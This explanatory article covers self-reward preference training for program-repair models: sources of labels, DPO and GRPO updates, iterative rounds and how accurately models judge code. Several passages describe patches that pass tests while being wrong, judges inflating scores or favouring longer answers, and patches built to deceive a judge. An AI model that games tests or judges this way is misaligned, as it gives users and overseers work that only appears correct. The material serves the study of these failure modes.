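# Self-reward training for code models: using a model's own judgements of its patches as a preference signal

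## What self-reward means when a model repairs code

Self-reward training is a method for improving a language model with its own feedback on its output. In program repair, the model writes several patches for one bug, a scorer grades them, and further training makes the well-graded patches more likely and the badly graded ones less likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Good fixes and tests take people time to write, so a policy that could grade its own attempts would have much more to learn from, but one that grades badly trains on its own mistakes. In a fair amount of the published work, the grade comes from something other than the policy, and readers can't tell from the name "self-reward" when this is the case.

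The underlying task is automated program repair, in which a system takes faulty code and some evidence of the fault and produces a patch, a change to the code that removes the fault. The survey *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) describes the usual pipeline. A system locates the fault, gathers the surrounding code, generates a patch, and checks the patch by compiling it, running tests or applying some other program analysis.

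### One bug and three patches

Take a Python function that should report whether a year is a leap year:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

In the Gregorian calendar a century year is a leap year only if 400 divides it, so 2000 was one and 1900 was not. The function ignores this and returns True for 1900. Suppose the project has three unit tests. A unit test is a short piece of code that runs a function on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. Here the tests expect True for 2024, False for 2023 and False for 1900, and the test for 1900 fails. The developer who fixed the bug wrote the following line, which serves as the reference patch, the known answer:

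```python
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

A model asked for three patches might return these:

```python
# correct
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return year % 400 == 0
    return year % 4 == 0

# overfitted
    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0

# broken
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0
```

The correct patch gives the right answer for every year, though its code differs from the developer's. The overfitted patch passes all three tests but gives the wrong answer for 2000. The broken patch is missing its closing parenthesis, so Python cannot compile it.

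Overfitted patches are common enough that repair researchers count plausible and correct patches separately. In *BRIEF*, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call a patch plausible if the project compiles and passes all available developer tests, and correct if it implements the intended behaviour. They ran two repair systems on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs with developer fixes, and compared the plausible patches with those fixes, by hand when the two were not syntactically equivalent. One system, ReinFix, running on the model GPT-6-Luna, produced plausible patches for 293 of 835 bugs and correct ones for 203. In their main comparison of eight set-ups, 14 to 33 percent of the plausible patches were wrong, depending on the set-up.

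The same distinction affects pass@k, the standard score for models that get several tries. It estimates the chance that at least one of k sampled patches is acceptable to a given scorer. If the model writes n patches and the scorer accepts c of them, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that a random draw of k patches contains no accepted one. For the leap-year bug the three visible tests accept two patches out of three, which makes pass@1 two thirds and pass@2 exactly 1. Add a test for the year 2000 and the same three patches score one third and two thirds. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair*, who coded 66 repair systems, warn that one benchmark name can cover different bug sets, different values of k and tests of different strength, so that scores from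 two papers often cannot be compared.

### What training on correct fixes leaves out

The usual way to teach a model repair is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The training data pair each piece of buggy code x with its reference patch y, and training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the reference patches more probable. Over n such pairs it minimises the loss

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ).

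Only reference patches appear in this formula. A model may write the overfitted leap-year patch nine times out of ten, and SFT will never present that patch to it as a mistake. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of the reference patch takes some away from other texts, but nothing in the loss singles out the errors this particular model tends to make. The broken patch matches the reference character for character until the end, so training on the reference raises the probability of all the text in it. Only the last step, where the model either writes the parenthesis or stops, lowers its probability.

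Preference training supplies the missing information through preference pairs, each made up of two patches for the same bug. A person or an automated judge marks the better patch as chosen and the other as rejected, and training raises the probability of the chosen patch relative to the rejected one. For the leap-year bug, the most useful pair contains the correct patch and the overfitted one, because they differ only in how they handle years such as 2000, which is what the model needs to learn.

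People have traditionally supplied the preference judgements for chat assistants, but they are slow to judge code. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had 18 developers compare pairs of programs, with three developers judging each pair. Each judgement took 7.8 minutes on average, so a single label took 23.4 person-minutes and cost about $6.10 at California's minimum wage. Ten thousand labels would take 3,900 hours and cost $61,000, and experienced developers usually earn more than the minimum wage.

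The labels were also imperfect. Developers' majority votes identified the correct program 84.9 percent of the time but the more secure one only 59.7 percent of the time, largely because the developers marked most of the security pairs as ties. When Liu and colleagues asked which program people would rather use, they got 145 pairs without conflicting preferences from 309 tasks. The correctness comparisons came from small benchmark exercises. A patch to a large project would probably take longer to judge, since the reviewer also has to understand the surrounding code.

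### From human feedback to self-reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback has a language model supply the preferences instead, which *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes as a way to reduce reliance on human labels. The model giving the feedback can be a separate, often stronger one. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the same model to answer and to judge. After initial training on human-written examples, it answered prompts, scored its own answers and trained on the best and worst of them. They argued that human preference data limit the quality of the training signal, and that a separate, frozen reward model cannot improve as the policy does. Their experiment covered general instructions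 and did not include program repair. The term has since been applied to repair, where there are more ways to get a label.

### Four places a label can come from

The table shows how four sources of labels would treat the leap-year patches, and what each brings in from outside the policy.

| Source of the label | Outside information | Correct patch | Overfitted patch | Broken patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
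| Agreement with the reference patch | The developer's finished fix | Reject, if the text must match | Reject | Reject, though its wording is the closest |
| Supplied tests | The developer's expected results for some inputs | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Self-written tests | What the code does when it runs | Accept, if the model's expected results are right | Reject, if a right test covers 2000 | Reject |
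| The model's own verdict or confidence | Nothing beyond the bug and its context | Depends on what the model has learned | Depends on what the model has learned | Probably reject |

Agreement with a reference patch draws on more human knowledge than any other row, since the developer has already solved the problem, but it is easy to measure badly. Exact matching rejects the correct leap-year patch along with the bad ones. BLEU, a softer measure that counts short runs of symbols shared by two texts, gives the broken patch 95 out of 100, the correct patch 49 and the overfitted patch 43. (These figures treat each name, number and operator as one symbol.) One remedy is to compare structure as well as wording. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) does this by combining BLEU with a comparison of syntax trees, data flow and control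 flow. The model trained this way often wrote patches that had the same meaning as the human fix but different syntax, which exact matching would reject.

Supplied tests give less of the answer because they specify what the code should do on only a few inputs. The correct and overfitted patches both pass, so the tests can't rank one above the other, which is the most important preference here. They can only be used to train the model to prefer either patch to code that does not compile. Training on test results is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, not self-reward.

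When the policy writes its own tests, running them still shows how the code behaves on those inputs, which reading the code cannot guarantee. But the policy also chooses the expected values. Suppose it writes a test that expects True for 2000. The overfitted patch fails and the correct one passes, so training gets the preference pair that the developer's tests could not provide. If the policy has instead learned the false rule that century years are never leap years, its test expects False and the two labels swap, so they are wrong even though the code was actually run. *DSTC* (2024) builds preference pairs for code generation from self-written programs and tests in this general way.

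A self-reward system can rely on outside help even when it uses no reference code. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) discusses CURE, which trains a program writer and a test writer together. CURE's main version uses no reference programs, but it uses ground-truth unit tests to help label the programs the model generates.

The last source is the policy's own judgement. The policy can act as a judge, meaning a language model that grades code by reading it without running it. The score can also be the policy's confidence, such as the probability it gives to its own answer, or the answer most of its samples agree on can count as right. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) groups majority votes, confidence and entropy (a measure of how spread out the model's predictions are) together as self-generated rewards. None of these adds new information about the leap-year bug. A policy that has learned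 the 400-year rule well enough to apply it while reading will favour the correct patch, but otherwise it may well favour the overfitted patch, which is shorter and passes every visible test. A judge could even overlook the missing parenthesis, since nothing compiles the code.

### What the name covers, and what a result then shows

Researchers use the label "self-reward" for all of these four sources except supplied tests. Its use for reference patches is the most surprising. *Hit The Bullseye On The First Shot* (Jiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes "self-reward feedback" for repairing security vulnerabilities, but its method checks whether the model's patches are correct by comparing them with fixes collected from GitHub.

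The term "self-reward" is used more loosely for self-written tests. *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes self-rewarding mechanisms as ones in which models generate their own feedback for training, which fits self-written tests well. The paper then separates execution from confidence and voting, treating execution as a more objective proxy for correctness. Its system can train with no labelled problems, and an optional version uses as few as ten to keep its selection of good programs calibrated.

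Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, define self-reward more strictly: the policy improves using its own feedback, "without relying on additional rules or external models". Taken literally, this allows only the policy's own verdict or confidence, yet they also include rewards learned from labelled data. They count majority voting as self-reward too, whereas *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) classifies it as an external reward, although all the votes come from the model.

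The distinction between the four sources matters because they support different conclusions. If a policy repairs more bugs after training on pairs labelled by reference patches, that is evidence that its own wrong patches are useful training data when paired with a human fix. It isn't evidence that the policy can recognise a good patch, because the method doesn't require the policy to judge patches. The method also can't be used on bugs that nobody has fixed yet. A gain from training with supplied tests likewise shows what a model can learn from a developer's description of correct behaviour.

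A gain from self-written tests supports the stronger claim that the behaviour the policy expects in its tests is right often enough, once checked against real runs, to correct its code. If training on the policy's own verdicts or confidence worked, it would show the most, because it would mean the model has information about correctness that its first attempts don't use. Other explanations are also hardest to rule out in this case. Pan and colleagues caution that some of the improvements reported for confidence and entropy rewards may come from data contamination, meaning that the model had already been trained on the benchmark's problems before the self-reward training began.

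## The training loop, from sampled patches to an updated model

Self-reward training runs in rounds, and the model that comes out of one round writes and scores the patches in the next.

```
for each round:
    for each bug:
        sample N patches from the current policy
        score each patch several times and average the scores
        if the highest and lowest averages differ,
            save those two patches as a preference pair
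    train the policy on the saved pairs
```

Yuan and colleagues followed this procedure, and later systems mostly change individual steps. The most detailed round-by-round results come from chat and mathematics, so they show how the loop behaves but not how many bugs a model trained with it would fix.

### Sampling patches that differ

The policy must generate patches of different quality for the scorer to rank. A language model draws each token, which is a word or piece of a word, at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how even that distribution is. At temperature T, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one.

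Suppose that, at the token where the leap-year patches diverge, the policy gives probability 0.9 to the token that leads to the overfitted patch and 0.1 to the one that leads to the correct patch. At temperature 1, the odds are 9 to 1. At 0.7, they become about 23 to 1, and the correct patch's share falls to 4 percent. A temperature above 1 would increase that share, but it would also make unlikely tokens more common everywhere else, and many of those break the code.

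Drawing more samples is the safer way to get variety. If each patch has a 10 percent chance of being correct, four samples include a correct one 34 percent of the time, and sixteen do 81 percent of the time. This takes more computation, since the policy has to write and score every extra patch. Yuan and colleagues drew four answers per prompt at temperature 0.7. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used seven at 0.8 and removed duplicates, while *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used sixteen.

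### Scoring and pairing

A judge that samples its verdicts can give the same patch a 3 one time and a 5 the next. Yuan and colleagues therefore averaged three scores per answer, each out of 5, and Wu and colleagues used eleven. If the errors are independent, averaging divides their typical size by the square root of the number of scores, which is about 1.7 for three scores and 3.3 for eleven. Averaging can't remove an error that all the scores share. For example, a policy that has wrongly learned that century years are never leap years may give the overfitted patch a high score all eleven times.

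The judge can also compare two patches directly instead of scoring each one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried both approaches on mathematics with GPT-4o as the judge. Its comparisons agreed with human evaluation at a rate of 0.88 and its scores at 0.32. But the comparisons were between single steps of a solution and the scores were for whole solutions, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from comparing and how much from judging something smaller. Comparing every pair also takes more judgements than scoring each patch, since four patches make 6 pairs and sixteen make 120. The number doubles if the judge compares each pair in both orders to cancel out any bias towards the patch it reads first.

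Once the patches have scores, the usual rule pairs the highest with the lowest, because a wide gap is less likely to be a scoring error. But suppose the policy writes four patches for a leap-year bug, and the judge gives the correct one 5, two differently worded overfitted ones 4 each, and one with an unclosed parenthesis 1. The rule pairs the correct patch with the broken one, which mainly teaches the policy to write valid syntax. The overfitted patches, which contain the mistake most worth correcting, go unused. Drawing more samples makes this more likely, since a larger group more often includes a broken patch. Removing patches that don't compile before pairing would help.

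If the highest and lowest scores are equal, Yuan and colleagues drop the pair, since any label would be arbitrary. The loop therefore learns only from bugs on which the policy's attempts vary, not from those it always repairs correctly or always gets wrong in the same way.

Yuan and colleagues found that training on preference pairs helped, whereas the simpler method of adding only the best-scoring answers as fine-tuning examples didn't.

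### The DPO update

Most versions of the loop train on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for human preferences. For one pair the loss is

L = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] ),

and training minimises its average over all pairs. The symbols mean the following:

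- x is the bug with its context, y⁺ the chosen patch and y⁻ the rejected one.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the policy, with its current parameters, writes patch y for bug x.
- π₀(y|x) is the same probability under a frozen copy of the policy, usually saved just before the update. Researchers call this copy the reference model, but it has nothing to do with the developer's reference patch.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm.
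- β is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the policy near the frozen copy.

The formula follows from a common goal in reinforcement learning, earning a high reward without moving far from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues use the known result that, for a reward r, the best policy multiplies the frozen copy's probability for each patch by e^(r/β) and rescales. Solving for r gives β times the log of π/π₀, plus a term that depends only on the bug. That term cancels when two patches for the same bug are compared, so DPO can use the log-ratios in place of the reward, without training a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues then assume that the probability of one patch beating another is σ of the difference in their rewards. The DPO loss is the negative log of that probability for the labels in the training data.

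In an example pair, the correct leap-year patch is chosen and the overfitted one is rejected. Partway through training, the correct patch has a log-ratio of +2, which makes it about 7.4 times as probable as it was under the frozen copy. The overfitted patch has a log-ratio of −3, so its probability is about a twentieth of what it was under the frozen copy. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, σ(0.5) is about 0.62, and the loss is about 0.47. At the start of training, both log-ratios were zero, so the loss was 0.69.

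The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 would also give a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47, although the correct patch would be less probable than before. The loss can therefore fall while the policy becomes less likely to write either patch and the probability shifts to other, unscored text.

DPO also gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The weight is σ(−margin), or 0.38 in the example. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. In self-reward training, however, a pair can look wrongly ordered because the judge mislabelled it. If the judge had swapped the two labels in the example, the margin would be −0.5 and the weight 0.62, so the mislabelled pair would get more weight than the correctly labelled one.

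### GRPO, which uses every score

Pairing throws away all but two of the patches, and it discards the size of the gap between them as well. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses all the scores. The policy writes a group of G patches for a bug, and each patch gets an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁…r_G) / (standard deviation of r₁…r_G),

where rᵢ is its reward. The update makes the tokens of a patch more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can change, and a penalty keeps the policy near a frozen copy.

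For the four leap-year patches with scores of 5, 4, 4 and 1, the mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5. The correct patch gets an advantage of +1, the overfitted ones +0.33 each and the broken one −1.67. GRPO would make the overfitted patches more probable because the broken patch pulls the group's mean below their score. With a third overfitted patch scoring 4 in place of the broken one, the correct patch would get +1.73 and the overfitted ones −0.58 each.

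Since each patch is measured only against its group, the group has to be large enough to give a fair average. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this is why GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than similar methods. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question. Its rewards came from a separate model trained on whether answers were correct, so it wasn't self-reward training, but the formula works with any score.

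GRPO normally runs online, with the policy writing new samples after every small update. Each round of the DPO loop is offline, because the policy writes all its patches first and then trains on that fixed set. Offline training is easier to run, and the judge can process the patches in bulk. But as the policy trains, the patches resemble its current output less and less. *DeepSeekMath* compared online and offline versions of a simpler method, fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. The two versions performed about the same early in training, but the online version was clearly ahead later.

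Chen and colleagues argue mathematically for the same conclusion. If the policy often writes a certain bad answer and the fixed data never include it, no preference pair lowers that answer's probability, and the best answer's probability stays low however long training continues. Fresh samples will soon contain any mistake that the policy makes often. Drawing new samples at the start of each DPO round is a compromise between using fixed data and sampling continuously, and it takes little compute.

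### The first full test

Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. To make the judging examples, they had a model write evaluations of answers that people had already ranked, and kept the evaluations whose scores matched the human ranking. They call the resulting model M1, or "iteration 1", although they had not yet trained it on its own judgements.

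M1 then wrote four answers to each new prompt and judged each answer three times. This produced 3,964 preference pairs, and DPO training on them with β = 0.1 gave M2. M2 repeated the process, and training on the resulting 6,942 pairs gave M3. A separate, fixed model wrote the prompts.

| | SFT on answers only | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of self-reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | – | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
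| Judge's pairwise accuracy (%) | 65.1 | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Maths, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.93 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| Other categories (out of 10) | 8.60 | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| Average answer length | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

AlpacaEval 2 is a set of 805 chat prompts. GPT-4 compares the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rate, which is the share of comparisons the model wins, doubled over two rounds. The scores out of 10 come from MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to harder questions over two turns. Pairwise accuracy is how often the judge puts two answers in the same order as people did.

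The judge's improvement attracted attention because nothing in the self-reward rounds trained it to judge. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it improved because it got better at following instructions in general. But most of its improvement during training came from human data. Examples built from human rankings added 13.6 percentage points of accuracy before the two self-reward rounds added 3 more. Yuan and colleagues also used another outside model, Claude 2, to compare answers from successive checkpoints and decide when to stop each training run.

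The results closest to program repair were the weakest. Scores for maths, code and reasoning rose by 0.24 points over the SFT model, about half the gain in the other categories. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 60.3 percent for M1 to 57.7 percent for M3. Yuan and colleagues note that their starting prompts contained few reasoning tasks. They also conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. Repairing an unfamiliar bug may require more than existing knowledge.

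Answers also became more than twice as long. Language models that grade chat answers tend to favour longer ones, so length may explain part of the rise in win rate. The researchers also preferred the later models in a blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts, but people can favour long answers too, and extra length does not improve a patch.

### Changes to the judge

Yuan and colleagues let the judge change with the policy. A frozen judge is easier to interpret, since its accuracy on a given set of patches stays the same and its scores are comparable across rounds. But as the policy changes, it may write patches that a frozen judge grades inaccurately. *DeepSeekMath* retrained its reward model between rounds to address this, using new samples mixed with 10 percent old data. An updating judge may keep up with the policy, though it doesn't always improve. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments,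 a 7-billion-parameter model's judging accuracy stayed between 91.6 and 92.8 percent over three rounds, while its maths score rose.

Wu and colleagues' Meta-Rewarding method trains the judge directly. The same model has a third role as meta-judge, in which it reads two judgements of one answer and picks the better one. DPO trains the model on the resulting preference pairs of judgements alongside the pairs of answers. To keep answers from getting longer, the method picks the shortest answer among those with scores near the top.

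Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta-Rewarding reached a win rate of 39.4 percent after four rounds, compared with 35.5 percent for ordinary self-reward with the same length control. Both win rates are length-controlled, meaning they adjust for GPT-4's preference for long answers. It is not clear that a better judge explains the difference. Wu and colleagues measured how often each judge agreed with GPT-4 about which answers were best and worst. Meta-Rewarding's judge was ahead in the first three rounds, but by the fourth the figures were 64.5 and 64.4 percent.

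The meta-judge also became biased toward higher scores. It preferred the judgement that gave the higher score 63 percent of the time at first, and 98 percent one round later. The judge learned from this to score more generously. Its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

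Chen and colleagues' method, DICE, removes the judging prompt. After DPO training, β times the log of π/π₀, called the implicit reward, works as a reward for any answer. In the worked pair, the correct patch would get +0.2 and the overfitted one −0.3. DICE samples new answers, ranks them by this reward and trains on the best and worst.

DICE needs a model that has already had one round of DPO on outside preference data, and in effect it extends those earlier labels to new answers. Using it for repair would first require a set of labelled patch pairs. On chat, DICE's labels were fairly good, matching GPT-4o's preferences for 69.8 percent of 500 pairs, compared with 62.4 percent for a separate reward model trained on the same data. With the unadjusted implicit reward, the preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, so Chen and colleagues subtracted a penalty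 for length. They also mixed some of the original preference data back into each round.

Zhang and colleagues had their model judge individual steps of a maths solution instead of the whole solution. The model writes six candidates for each step and compares them with one another. The best and worst become a preference pair, and the solution continues from the best. Training can then correct the step that went wrong instead of penalising the whole solution. A one-line patch has no such steps, but in a larger repair a judge could separately grade where the policy located the fault, what it decided the code should do and how it changed the code. Zhang and colleagues' starting judge was again trained with outside help, using examples from OpenAI's o1 and from a reward model trained on labelled solution steps.

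With step-level training, a 72-billion-parameter model's average score over six maths benchmarks rose from 55.9 to 60.6 percent, while with ordinary self-reward it fell from 57.1 to 55.8. Both changes come mostly from a few problems. Two of the benchmarks are competitions with 30 and 40 problems, and each counts as much in the average as the larger benchmarks. Solving eight more competition problems accounts for about four fifths of the step-level gain, and solving three fewer accounts for the whole decline under ordinary self-reward. The 7-billion-parameter model's results are better evidence for judging steps. On MATH, a much larger benchmark, step-level training raised its accuracy by 3.8 points and ordinary self-reward by 1.2.

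### How many rounds help

The table shows scores after each round for the methods of Wu et al., Chen et al. and Zhang et al. The chat figures are length-controlled win rates, and the maths figures are averages over the six benchmarks. Each row starts with the model's score just before its first self-reward round.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
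| Self-reward with length control (chat) | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Meta-Rewarding (chat) | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
| Prompted self-judge, Llama 3 (chat) | 18.2 | 20.3 | 21.8 | 16.9 | – |
| DICE, Llama 3 (chat) | 18.2 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 20.6 | – |
| Self-reward, 72B (maths) | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 55.8 | – |
| Step-level self-reward, 72B (maths) | 55.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 | – |

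All six improved in the first round, and by the third some were still rising while others had lost much of their gain. DICE also dropped in the third round with a second model, Zephyr 7B, from 20.7 to 14.0. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts every round contributed. Wu and colleagues drew 5,000 prompts from a pool of 20,000 for each round and saw no such drop, which fits that explanation, but they also used a different starting model and judge.

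Self-judgement can't be the only cause of the decline. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds of DPO on chat data with labels from an outside reward model, and flipped one label in ten at random. Performance again peaked in the second round and fell in the third. They attribute this to using the previous round's model as the frozen copy, which carries any errors it learned from bad labels into the next update. Using a weighted average of all the earlier models as the frozen copy reduced the decline. Keeping the first round's data doesn't solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues gave Zephyr a second round on a fixed set of preference pairs, its win rate fell from 13.4 to 5.0 percent, well below the 12.7 it started with.

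Gains can also stop because the policy runs out of useful pairs. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured how much a model's answers improve when it filters them with its own checks. When the model checked answers by picking from multiple-choice options, this benefit fell almost to zero after one round of training on GSM8K. In another experiment, pass@k at large k fell from round to round, meaning the model's answers were becoming less varied. Less variety can leave fewer useful pairs. With the leap-year bug, if the policy's share of overfitted patches rises from 90 to 99 percent, the chance that four samples include a correct one drops from 34 to 4 percent.

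*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to keep the chosen and rejected answers in each pair different by taking the rejected answer from an earlier version of the model and the chosen answer from a later one, instead of taking both from the current version.

Repeated training can also strengthen traits other than quality. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tracked personality-like traits through repeated rounds of DPO on a small model. When each round started from the previous round's model, the traits mostly held steady or grew, and in some runs they became extreme. In another set-up, they grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset for each round, and they stopped growing after the second round. The number of rounds is therefore only one of the settings that matter. A repair team would do better to test each round's model on bugs it hasn't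 trained on and keep the best one.

A theoretical result that seems to conflict with this is about how confident a model is in its answers, not whether they are correct. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the harm done by a weak starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The reward in the proof is the log of the probability that the model gives its own answer, so each update makes likely answers more likely. A model counts as failing on a prompt when it gives its most likely answer a probability of one half or less, so a policy that writes the overfitted leap-year patch nine times out of ten would count as succeeding.

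## Scoring patches by having the model read them

A model that judges patches by reading them needs no tests and no working copy of the project, so it can grade an attempt at any bug. However, it has no test results to check its judgement against. Its value for training depends on how often it mistakes a wrong patch for a correct one, and on whether its mistakes favour particular kinds of patch.

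### Four forms of the score

A fairly good judge might grade the two leap-year patches that compile as follows (the grades are invented):

| Form of the score | Correct patch | Overfitted patch | Resulting preference pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdict | Yes | Yes | None |
| Probability of "yes" | 0.93 | 0.81 | Correct patch chosen |
| Points out of 5 | 4 | 4 | None |
| Pairwise choice | Better | Worse | Correct patch chosen |

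The simplest score is a yes/no verdict. In one prompt from *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), the judge reads a description of what a function should do and a candidate implementation, then answers 1 for correct or 0 for wrong and gives a reason. If the judge accepts two patches, the verdicts don't rank them, so the two can't form a preference pair.

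The probability of "yes" keeps more of what the model computed. Before writing a token, a language model gives every possible token a number called a logit. If z₁ is the logit for "yes" and z₀ the logit for "no", then

P(yes) = e^(z₁) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₀)).

*Dockerless* (2026) takes a patch's score from the logits of a single verdict token, but its judge also sees the developer's fix, so the label comes partly from a reference patch. A prompt in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) instead has the model write a probability between 0 and 1. Logits are most useful when the judge answers immediately. If it writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning usually determines the verdict, so the verdict token's probability is close to 0 or 1. Sampling several verdicts and using the share of "yes" answers as the score avoids this but takes more compute.

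A points rubric lists what a patch must do to earn each point, such as compiling, fixing the reported failure and leaving other behaviour unchanged. Patches can earn partial credit even when none of them is right.

In a pairwise choice, the judge reads two patches and picks the better one. This always produces a label, even when both patches are wrong.

### How accurate judges are on code

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested pairwise choice on 5,352 pairs, 2,409 of them pairs of repairs. Three strong models tried to repair wrong solutions to competition programming problems, using the error messages from failed tests. Each pair contains one repair that passes every test and another that fails at least one test. The judge's prompt contains the problem, the faulty code, the error message and both repairs. The judge compares each pair twice, once in each order, and guessing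 would score 50 percent.

| Judge | Reasons at length first | All repair pairs (%) | Hard repair pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 84.9 | 67.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes | 83.3 | 64.0 |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 78.2 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 75.1 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 71.5 | 46.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 65.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | No | 61.3 | 46.2 |
| Self-Taught-70B | No | 59.9 | 45.6 |

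Models that reason at length before answering did best, and Qwen3-8B beat judges several times its size, including Self-Taught-70B, which Meta trained on its own judgements without human labels. Scores on hard pairs are low partly because Jiang and colleagues rated a pair's difficulty by how many strong judges got it right. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 probably do better. But in self-reward training the policy is its own judge, and in published experiments it is often a small open model, so the lower rows may be a better guide to how well it judges.

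Jiang and colleagues also had ten open models score solutions to code-writing problems separately, from 1 to 5. About half of the pairs tied, which is why the researchers recommend pairwise choice. Ties matter less in training, because the loop drops tied pairs. QwQ-32B scored the correct solution higher in 46 percent of pairs and the wrong one higher in 7 percent. It therefore ordered 86 percent of untied pairs correctly, compared with 77 percent of all pairs when it chose directly between the two solutions. The untied pairs were probably easier, and some models did badly even on those. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B ordered only 40 percent of its untied pairs correctly.

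A policy may also judge its own code less accurately than another model's. Shown only the code, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct solution in 90 percent of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in only 73 percent of the pairs it had written itself. All twelve judges in this comparison did worse on Gemini 2.5 Pro's pairs, so the main reason is probably that its wrong solutions are more convincing, not that it was judging its own code. If a policy's wrong solutions also become more convincing as it improves, it will have to get better at judging to stay as accurate.

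Crupi and colleagues had eight models give yes/no verdicts on whether 2,686 Java and Python functions were correct, then compared the verdicts with test results. People wrote some of the functions, and the same eight models wrote the rest. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted 72 percent of the correct Java functions but also 50 percent of the wrong ones. In Python it accepted 46 percent of the correct functions and 35 percent of the wrong ones. DeepSeek Coder 1.3B accepted 82 percent of the correct Java functions and 79 percent of the wrong ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished correct functions from wrong ones.

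False acceptance was much rarer in Jin and Chen's *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026). They collected more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution. When asked only for a verdict, GPT-4o accepted 2.4 percent of the buggy solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises, and rejected 26.2 percent of the correct ones. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 17.1 percent of the buggy solutions and rejected 57.3 percent of the correct ones.

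One likely reason for the gap is that the HumanEval bugs were planted in working code, whereas Crupi and colleagues mostly used mistakes that models had made while trying to write correct code. They also planted small bugs in functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both correctly accepted, and the two judges then rejected at least 88 percent of the buggy versions. Not all of those rejections came from finding the bug, since GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21 percent of the Java functions and 36 percent of the Python ones after rewrites that didn't change what they did. A policy's failed patches are its own unintended mistakes, so results on planted bugs probably overstate how reliable self-judgement is.

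Judges can do better when people have already solved the problem. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), people manually compared patches for 79 kernel bugs with the developers' fixes, and the judge agreed with them about 90 percent of the time. By contrast, *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) cites a judge that averaged only 55.4 percent accuracy in detecting security patches designed to deceive it.

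### How wrong verdicts become wrong pairs

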